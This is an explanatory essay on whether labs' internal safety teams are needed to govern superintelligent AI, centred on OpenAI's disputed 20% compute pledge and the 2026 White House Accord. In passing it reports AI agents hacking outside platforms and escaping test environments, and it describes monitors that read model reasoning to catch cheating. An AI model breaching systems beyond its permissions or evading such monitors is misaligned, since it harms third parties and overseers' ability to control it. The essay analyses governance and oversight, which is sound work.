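# Can superintelligent AI be governed without well-funded, empowered safety teams inside the labs?

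## What a safety team does, and what its budget and authority consist of

A few companies train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People in the field call these companies frontier developers, or labs. An internal safety team is a group of lab employees whose main job is to study, test or reduce the dangers of the lab's own models. The lab's leaders decide how many people are on the team, how much computing power it gets and whether anyone has to follow its recommendations.

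The arrangement draws attention because the labs may build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026, American officials have also used "super intelligence" loosely to mean AI in general.) When OpenAI set up a team to work on the problem in July 2023, it admitted that it had no solution for controlling such a system, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). If the company is right, somebody has to find a solution, and most of the people looking for one under realistic conditions work for a lab.

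### The jobs called "safety"

The word covers at least five kinds of work, and a lab can be generous to one while it starves another.

Alignment research is work on making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* team page describes methods and datasets for training Claude, its model, to be helpful, harmless and honest, and tests of whether Claude stays that way across a broad range of circumstances. Some alignment research concerns models that do not exist yet. In December 2023, OpenAI's team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale analogy for people supervising a system smarter than they are.

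Dangerous-capability testing examines what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted badly unprompted. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a group that stress-tests models for such capabilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Its stated mission is to produce evidence of emerging risks and build prototype defences against them.

Safety teams design safeguards against misuse on the assumption that a model has a dangerous skill and that some users will try to get at it. The main tools are filters that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. People who build filters also have to attack them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round the filters) at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme,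 which pays people for the flaws they find. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran against its biological-weapons filters from April to September 2026. By its own assessment, the company met the goal ahead of its January 2027 target.

Safety teams monitor models while they work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. Monitors read a model's actions and its written reasoning. They catch cheating more easily when the plan to cheat appears in that reasoning, so safety teams also research whether such plans will keep appearing there.

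Security includes keeping thieves away from the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and preventing the model from escaping. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Security also involves a lot of routine work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

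Some of these jobs benefit the company commercially more than others. Stolen weights are a commercial loss, and a model that helps a terrorist would quickly cause a scandal, so even a lab that cared only about revenue would spend a good deal on security and preventing misuse. Research on how to control a system several generations away earns nothing this year. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a shift toward nearer-term work. In Kahn's account, their approach put far more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. That choice has a respectable scientific case, since experiments on real systems help correct theory. But it means that a lab can hire more "safety" staff without expanding its work on superintelligence.

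### Why computing power matters most, and who hands it out

An alignment proposal is usually a claim about how a trained model will behave. To test it, researchers have to train or run models repeatedly, changing something each time. Some behaviours appear only in large models, so experiments on small ones are a poor guide to them. This work requires graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that also train and run the company's products. Without GPUs, even a well-paid researcher can do little to test an idea.

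One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's safety team, which had about 25 people when the company disbanded it, published research, but that a lack of computing power ("compute") held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Leike was not a neutral witness, having just left after a quarrel with the company, and Kahn's other sources were anonymous, but five of them supported his account. OpenAI did not respond to the request for comment.

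Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, and that between those meetings researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. Executives decided on these requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the safety team when the answer was no, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune's request for comment. The safety team got its compute through the same quarterly process as everyone else, whatever OpenAI meant by its public promise of 20 per cent of its computing power.

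In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a similar procedure at OpenAI, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits", as they do at other large technology companies. Several people close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were often refused credits or got too few to validate their research. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January after his appeals for computing power and staff ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

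OpenAI rejected this account. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", and that it included hundreds of projects researchers had started themselves. Chen and the unnamed researchers could both be right, because long-term research on language models would count towards Chen's majority even if people with unfashionable ideas about other subjects lacked resources. People familiar with the Tworek dispute said that Pachocki doubted Tworek's scientific approach, and rejecting some proposals is part of a research director's job.

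The newspaper's report shows that compute at OpenAI goes to those who persuade a few executives, who are also responsible for the products that compete for the same chips. The report concerns research in general, so it is not evidence that safety teams fare worse than others. Kahn's account does show a safety team losing out in this way, but it covers only one team at one company.

It is also hard to know how much compute safety gets because nobody has settled what to count. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the extra compute its new monitoring uses. The figure matches the 2023 promise, but the two are almost unrelated, because monitoring compute is used to watch today's agents rather than to run alignment experiments. A lab could count monitoring as safety compute and publish an impressive share without giving its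 researchers any more compute. Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. Such a figure would mean little unless the lab also stated what it counted as safety.

### The parts of a budget and the parts of authority

A durable budget consists of staff, money and compute that company leaders cannot withdraw at will when priorities change. A budget can be large without being durable. In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and then began to move more than 100 others. This is a large increase in staff, but it also shows how quickly leaders can reassign a hundred people, and the reassignment itself does not prevent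 the same leaders from moving them back.

Money is the easiest of the three to provide, and people can receive plenty of it while remaining outside the lab. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a programme, running from September 2026 to February 2027, that gives external researchers a monthly stipend, mentors and credits for using OpenAI's models through its API, but no access to internal systems. The fellows can study a model's behaviour from the outside, but they cannot watch a training run or examine an unreleased model.

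Access of that kind is part of a safety team's authority, which is the recognised power to see what a company is building and to delay, change or stop it. Dividing authority into four parts is useful because companies often grant one and let people assume the rest.

- **Access to information.** ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI's own researchers use: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the engineers who did the work.
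- **A right to be heard.** Someone with power over the decision has to receive the team's objection before deciding. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing such judgements, and a board committee that can oversee them, though its wording is that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.
- **A right to delay.** The team can hold up a training run or a release until a test is finished. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. A review amounts to a right to delay only if the reviewers can withhold approval.
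- **A right to stop.** The team can refuse, and the people who want the model out cannot overrule it.

None of these does much alone. A team with a veto and no access would not know when to use it.

Labs have recently slowed down, but a lab can do this without its safety team having the power to make it. Anthropic postponed the first training stage of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI held back a model named GPT‑6.1 Astra. Both companies risked losing ground to competitors, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But a safety team doesn't have the power to slow a lab if the chief executive can refuse the next six-week delay.

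Labs' frontier safety frameworks leave unclear how much authority a safety team has. These documents set out which dangerous capabilities a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and the researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Because the study assessed only the documents, a team may have more or less power in practice, but power that isn't written down is hard to defend against a new chief executive.

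### Where a safety team sits: the three-lines model

Other industries faced this problem long ago, and banks in particular adopted a standard way of dividing the work, called the three-lines model, after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the usual version. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who take the risks and remain responsible for managing them. The second line helps, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board, which hires and fires the head of internal audit.

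According to the IIA, the second line may report directly to the board, but its roles are "never fully independent from management" because its advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. The independent role belongs to the auditors, who need unrestricted access to people and data and stay independent by making no management decisions themselves.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each role at an AI company. Research leads and product managers handle the risks, while risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff oversee how they do it. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these auditors cover models, the systems around them and the company's decision procedures.

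A technical safety team fits this chart badly because some of its researchers build the product by training a model to be honest, while others oversee it by testing whether the model is honest. The two groups may share a manager. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises separating the management of development from the management of testing. Schuett thought companies should arguably avoid giving oversight duties to technical safety teams at all, since such teams rarely regard risk management as their responsibility.

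In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. Critics of its record in finance say that the overseers are too close to the people who make the profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may see only what the first line chooses to show. Each complaint could apply to a lab. The model is useful for showing who answers to whom, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a proven way to reduce risk.

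### What the question asks

Asking whether superintelligent AI could be governed without well-funded, empowered safety teams inside the labs is asking whether those teams are necessary, meaning that every workable arrangement includes them. They could be necessary without being sufficient, that is, without being able to do the job with no outside help. If a lab gave its safety team everything it asked for and a disaster followed anyway, that would be strong evidence against sufficiency, but it would not show that internal teams are unnecessary. To show that, someone has to describe a form of control that works when the internal team is absent, underfunded or powerless.

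"Govern" is also ambiguous. It can mean controlling what one company trains, tests and releases, or controlling the whole industry, including firms that have no safety team and want none. Amodei's case for legislation depends on this distinction, because he argues that one developer's failure could put the public at risk even if most developers kept to good standards. A safety team at one lab has no say over its competitors. The gap might close if every lab had a strong team, but something other than those teams would have to ensure that every lab had one and kept it. Internal teams therefore cannot be sufficient to govern the industry, and whether they are necessary is disputed. For a single company, whether they are necessary and whether they are sufficient are both open questions.

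There are three main views on how to govern superintelligent AI. The first is that companies can govern themselves through their own frameworks, boards and published commitments, and that their leaders should stay free to move safety resources as the technology changes. The second is that internal safety teams are indispensable because nobody else has both the access and the skill, so their budgets and authority need protection from the executives above them. The third is that control should rest with outside regulators, auditors and evaluators, whose power to say no would not depend on the goodwill of the people they examine.

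## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power

People on every side of this disagreement cite OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had at the time for the problem, then broke up the team in May 2024. Several people who knew the team's work said it had never received close to that much.

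### What OpenAI announced

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The company gave them four years to solve the core technical problems.

The team's plan required a lot of compute. People can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are, so the team meant to build an AI roughly as good as a human at alignment research and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team planned to train this system by using AI to help people assess the output of other AI. Researchers would then check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. They also meant to train some misaligned models deliberately, to test whether their methods caught them. No customer would pay for such a model, so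 these experiments depend on someone giving up chips that could earn money.

The announcement words the promise in two ways. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and dedicating a fifth of its compute "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years for research on aligning superintelligence. There it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute, so the 20% sounds more like a budget for the research problem.

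People began shortening the promise at once. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He left out "secured to date", an important qualification that limited the promise to a share of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

### From the board crisis to the team's end

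In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* that Sutskever later said in court that he had long-standing concerns about Altman's truthfulness and management style. He said he backed Altman's return, after Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff and most of them threatened to quit, because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

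Altman was back in less than a week. Sutskever left the board and, according to Kahn's sources, never returned to work, although he remained an employee until May. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the shortage was worst in the months after the crisis. One disagreed and said the team had struggled to get compute from the start.

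If the five are right, the team's compute depended on one executive's standing and suffered when he lost an unrelated dispute. The lone dissenter's account is worse for OpenAI, because it would mean the company was failing to deliver even while its chief scientist, who sat on its board, was running the team.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike announced his the next day, according to CNN (2024). Kahn dates Leike's resignation to that Friday, when Leike explained it publicly. OpenAI told CNN that it had begun to dissolve the team "in recent weeks" and was moving its members into other research groups. By the company's account, then, the break-up began before either leader announced he was leaving. Kahn reports that the company told the remaining staff about the break-up after both had resigned. Both accounts can be true if the reorganisation began before most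 of the team heard of it.

Leike's explanation, in a series of posts on X, is the best evidence from a named source. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had "reached a breaking point". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, and its research was getting harder to do. He also thought that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and societal impact, and he feared that it was not on course to get these right.

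Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. Leike had complained that his team was sometimes short of compute, but he had not accused OpenAI of breaking the 20 per cent promise. A team could run short even if it was getting everything it had been promised.

Sutskever, by contrast, wrote when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person) that was "both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported. This is evidence against treating both departures as protests, but it is weak because people leaving OpenAI at the time had strong financial reasons to be polite.

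### How much the team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said that its allocation never came near 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and that executives routinely refused its requests for more.

The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back equity they had already earned if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity. The company later promised US senators that it wouldn't enforce non-disparagement terms unless they bound both sides. The threat gave truthful sources good reason to stay anonymous, so the anonymity should not count heavily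 against the story.

The evidence has more serious gaps. Kahn reports that the team received far less than a fifth, but gives no figure and cites no internal document. The sources were close to the team and would have known when its requests were refused, so they could say with some confidence that it had too few chips. They were less well placed to say how much compute other groups used for alignment.

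Two years later, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker, which Semafor describes in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

This figure agrees with what Kahn's sources said, but it should be treated with caution. Tech Brew does not give its source or say what it is a percentage of. The summary says the investigation was based on Sutskever's memos and on notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, but Amodei left OpenAI more than two years before the team existed, so his notes can't be the source. Second-hand reports also lose details. Tech Brew quotes Altman as telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional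 AI safety, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that they "don't really fit". The difference is unimportant here, but at least one of the two outlets has misquoted him, and an equally small error in a percentage would matter.

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have settled the matter. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in California in spring 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News. Piedmont Exedra reports that she described Superalignment's job as keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control. Mira Murati, one of the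 executives who had decided on Superalignment's requests for chips, testified by video. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports her complaints that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

However, no sworn figure for the team's share of compute has come to light. The lawyers had little reason to look for one, because the dispute was over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business and the judge had warned them not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, as ABC News reported. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke its compute promise.

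### Whom the compute was for

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research (US Senate, 2024). They also asked what steps it would take to do so or, if it had no such plan, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered nine days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported him as saying that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, but mentions no figure or steps. OpenAI's position was that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team's. Altman said much the same the next day in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, describing a commitment to allocate "at least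 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI is partly right. Many critics described the pledge as compute for the team. Days after the resignations, for example, the law professor Peter Salib wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the company had pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to Superalignment. The opening of the announcement suggests this, but the fuller passage does not support it, because OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute.

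But Altman's version is also broader than what the company announced. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. It said this was in addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and dealing with misuse, bias and disinformation. That existing work counts as safety work "across the entire company", but the 20 per cent was not meant for it. The most natural reading, which lies between the two, is that any team could use the compute if it was working on aligning superintelligence.

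On this reading, the team's shortage of compute doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because other groups might have used the rest. If the team really had 1 to 2 per cent, though, other groups would have needed 9 to 19 times as much for the same problem to bring the total up to a fifth, even though OpenAI had called the team its chief research bet. That is possible, since applying a method to a large model can take far more compute than inventing it. But it is hard to believe without figures, and OpenAI gave the senators an assurance instead.

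### How much a fifth would have been

The size of the promise was even less clear than its recipient. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year for four years, or 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. (That 1 or 2 per cent was an example of a possible schedule. It is not a measurement, and it does not corroborate the New Yorker's figure.)

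Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the readings are. Let C be the compute OpenAI could use in one year at the time of the pledge. Assume, for illustration, that its compute triples every year, giving it C in the first year, then 3C, 9C and 27C, for a total of 40C over the four years. Each percentage in the table is a share of the company's compute in the relevant year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
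|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of C, spread evenly over four years | 0.05C (5%) | 0.05C (1.7%) | 0.05C (0.6%) | 0.05C (0.2%) | 0.2C |
| A fifth of C every year | 0.2C (20%) | 0.2C (6.7%) | 0.2C (2.2%) | 0.2C (0.7%) | 0.8C |
| A fifth of each year's current compute | 0.2C (20%) | 0.6C (20%) | 1.8C (20%) | 5.4C (20%) | 8C |

The largest total is forty times the smallest, mostly because of growth in OpenAI's compute. If that compute stayed flat, the second and third readings would both come to 0.8C, and if it doubled each year instead of tripling, the third would come to 3C. On the first reading, OpenAI could meet the literal terms of its promise while the share going to superintelligence alignment fell from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent as its models became more capable. Even if the company saved most of the compute for the end, spending 1 per cent of C in each of the first three years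 and the remaining 17 per cent in the fourth, alignment would receive only about 0.6 per cent of the fourth year's compute.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because a company can secure compute by signing for capacity that a supplier will deliver years later. If OpenAI had contracted for 10C (an invented number) by July 2023, a fifth would be 2C, which matches none of the rows above.

The words "secured to date" rule out the 8C reading, because they base the promise on the compute OpenAI had arranged by July 2023. But most people would take "20 per cent of our compute" in the 8C sense, and the pledge sounds that way in Leike's launch post and the senators' letter. It also sounds that way in Altman's post of August 2024, which omits the reference to compute already secured. Taken literally, his post describes a promise up to forty times as large as the one OpenAI had made. He presumably meant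 the original promise, since he introduced it with "as we said last july".

Whether the reported 1 to 2 per cent amounts to a broken promise also depends on when the computing power was due. The team lasted a little over ten months. If OpenAI owed 5 per cent of C a year, evenly spread, about 4.3 per cent of C was due by the time Leike left, and the team had received less than half of it. If the company owed the full 20 per cent in the first year, the team was getting at most a tenth of that. If most of it was due in the fourth year, 1 or 2 per cent was on schedule. These comparisons assume that the New Yorker's figure is a share of C and that the team was the only recipient.

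OpenAI could technically use the last of these defences, but it is weak. The company had set itself a four-year deadline to solve the problem, and a team that got most of its chips in the final year would have little time to learn from the results. OpenAI was also refusing the team's requests for more compute, which would be odd if it was holding a large reserve for them.

### Why OpenAI ended the team

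Salib considers several explanations and settles on the bleakest, that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He argues that for someone worried about dangerous AI, there was probably no better place to work than the leading lab, with its models and money. If safety work had become obsolete, Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid, prestigious jobs at OpenAI making AI more capable. Because they left instead, Salib thinks they must have concluded that the company had abandoned safety work.

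The argument is a good answer to the idea that Leike was defending an obsolete department, but a weaker explanation of why everybody left. Sutskever had voted to fire his chief executive and lost, which is reason enough to leave a company regardless of what it spends on safety. Salib also allows for honest disagreement inside OpenAI about how dangerous the technology was, but he thinks that ending the team within a year would still have been wildly irresponsible. Someone could accept that judgement about how the company should have acted under uncertainty without believing that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety.

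An OpenAI spokesperson told CNN that spreading the researchers across the company would help it achieve its superalignment objectives. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this possibility seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The idea is sensible, because researchers who work alongside the people building a model may influence it more than a separate group whose papers nobody has to read. But it explains only what happened to the staff, not what happened to the compute. OpenAI could have dissolved the team and still set aside a fifth of its July 2023 compute for the same research, but nothing in its public replies shows that it did.

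The case is popular partly because it fits every view of how labs should be governed. People who trust companies to govern themselves can say that leaders changed their minds about the best way to do safety research, as they should in a fast-moving field. Those who favour strong internal teams can say that good researchers failed because nothing protected their budget. Advocates of outside control can say that the public learned of the shortage only when people risked their shares to talk about it. All three descriptions could be true at once, so the case doesn't show which view is right.

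This one case shows that a lab can make a prominent, quantified safety promise and disband the team most closely associated with it within a year. It doesn't show how often labs do this, and OpenAI was an unusual company going through an unusual crisis in 2023 and 2024. No one knows what the team would have discovered with all the computing power it wanted.

### What the promise lacked

A more carefully written promise would have prevented nearly all of the dispute. OpenAI did not define "compute", which could mean chips, hours of use, money or calculations performed. The choice matters if the team really was working on the oldest hardware, since an hour on an old chip supports less research than an hour on a new one. OpenAI also set no schedule beyond the four years, so no one could say at any given moment that it was behind.

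The promise also did not name a recipient. If it had entitled a specific group to the compute, that group's leaders could have treated a refusal as a breach. Instead, Leike and his colleagues had to ask for extra chips like anyone else, and when OpenAI dissolved their team, it could say that the commitment continued without them. The company also did not promise to report how much compute it provided. In two years, reporters have found one approximate percentage, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI has never released its own figure.

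Finally, nobody was entitled to enforce the promise. OpenAI's board could fire the chief executive, but Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire him, testified that the board had not been confident it was properly informed, according to Courthouse News. The senators could ask questions, but their letter did not compel OpenAI to produce its records. Until July 2027, when the four years in the announcement end, OpenAI can maintain that it is keeping its promise, and outsiders do not have the figures to prove it wrong.

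## The case that companies can govern themselves

Supporters of self-government argue that a lab understands its own models better than any official could, can fix a bad rule within days, and loses staff and customers and faces lawsuits if it is careless. This argument doesn't depend on AI executives being unusually virtuous. On this view, OpenAI's 20 per cent promise shows that companies should write better promises, and lawmakers needn't take the decisions away from them.

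### Knowledge and speed

The people who train a model have seen its earlier versions, its failures in testing and its behaviour inside the company. A regulator has to learn all this from them, and by the time it has, the next model may have arrived. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

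Rules can also miss a danger altogether. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A law drafted two years earlier could easily have concentrated on harmful chatbot answers and omitted this danger. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that rules imposed in advance tend to prescribe too much and harm innovation, whereas companies that accept broad duties and let outsiders audit them can adapt as the systems change.

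Labs know more than anyone else about their models, but that knowledge helps only if the people in charge act on it, and at OpenAI they seem not to have done so. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders also don't always hear about problems from the company. *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, in The Indian Express, says OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked a third outside platform, a German-language wiki, after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needs to change how and when it reports such attacks.

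### Customers, insurers and courts

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made the commercial argument at the White House in September 2026 when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned," as Basu reports. A bank won't let an AI agent into its systems if the developer's last agent broke into someone else's. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless labs or their customers more for coverage.

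Existing law could also punish carelessness. If a model causes damage, the victims can sue, and a court can ask whether the lab took reasonable care. The Cato Institute argues that audits would help a court tell recklessness from a true accident. It also suggests that courts could come to judge other companies by a standard that the leading ones adopt voluntarily. A public promise may carry legal weight too, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could act against a lab that broke it.

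Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion wants to release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so any precaution that removes the risk for less than that is worth buying. But the lab can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. If it cared only about liability, it would turn down a precaution that cost $5 billion. Insurance doesn't close the gap between the lab's expected loss and the expected damage, since no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. That gap grows with the size of the disaster, and people worry about superintelligence mainly because it could cause very large ones.

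Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks existing liability is not enough and wants regulation in addition to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes him on this and agrees.

### Amodei's Race to the Top

Amodei has the most developed theory of how one careful company could improve the others. He calls it the Race to the Top. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains, it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, and then relies on competition to spread it. For recruitment, it works like this:

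1. Anthropic becomes known for some practice, which Amodei calls X.
2. A candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of X.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. After a few such conversations, "almost without fail", the other companies become much more interested in X.

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He adds that, more slowly, rivals can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed analyses of the risks can help the public oversee AI companies. He compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to direct it, and he thinks people underestimate it for the same reason.

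The recruiting story is plausible, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, in which he names neither a practice nor a rival that adopted one. Mowshowitz has a smaller worry, that candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other labs a false idea of how much it matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

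A more serious limitation is that candidates can reward labs only for what they can see. They can check whether a lab publishes risk reports, but not how many chips its safety team received last quarter. OpenAI's 20 per cent promise might have attracted a conscientious researcher whether or not the chips arrived. So the Race to the Top probably does more to encourage published frameworks and public pledges than to increase safety budgets.

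Candidates also have influence only while labs need them. METR's researchers believe that help from AI explains much of Anthropic's faster progress. If AI takes over more of the research, losing a good candidate will hurt a lab less, and candidates may lose their influence just as the systems become most dangerous.

A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets is still badly inadequate, so rivals who copy it are racing to superintelligence without becoming safe enough. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place. That weakens the case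 for leading, but how much depends on how quickly the effect fades as a company falls behind, which nobody has measured.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, self-government became the stated policy of the American government. President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The text fills a single page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces its main terms, under which each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

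1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team, which the company must "empower", to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, to assess whether the controls work.
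4. An independent committee of the board, to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The safety team promised in the second layer only checks whether existing controls work, which is closer to internal audit than to research. A lab could fully keep this promise without employing anyone to work out how to control a system smarter than people.

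"Empower" is also undefined. The fourth layer gives the internal teams a route to the board, which could help a great deal when an executive wants to ignore them. But none of the four layers gives the teams a right to delay a training run or stop a release. The layers also set no minimum for staff, money or compute, so a company could count a team of three as empowered.

The signatories left other important matters open. They named no common auditor and chose no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Cato Institute, which broadly admires the agreement, asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust" and what would happen if they were not. It worries that leaving this unsettled gives officials too much freedom to punish a lab with little justification. Officials could just as easily do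 nothing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it as a contract.

That leaves the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the force's task as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology. An official with both jobs may hesitate to sue a leading American lab over a loosely worded promise.

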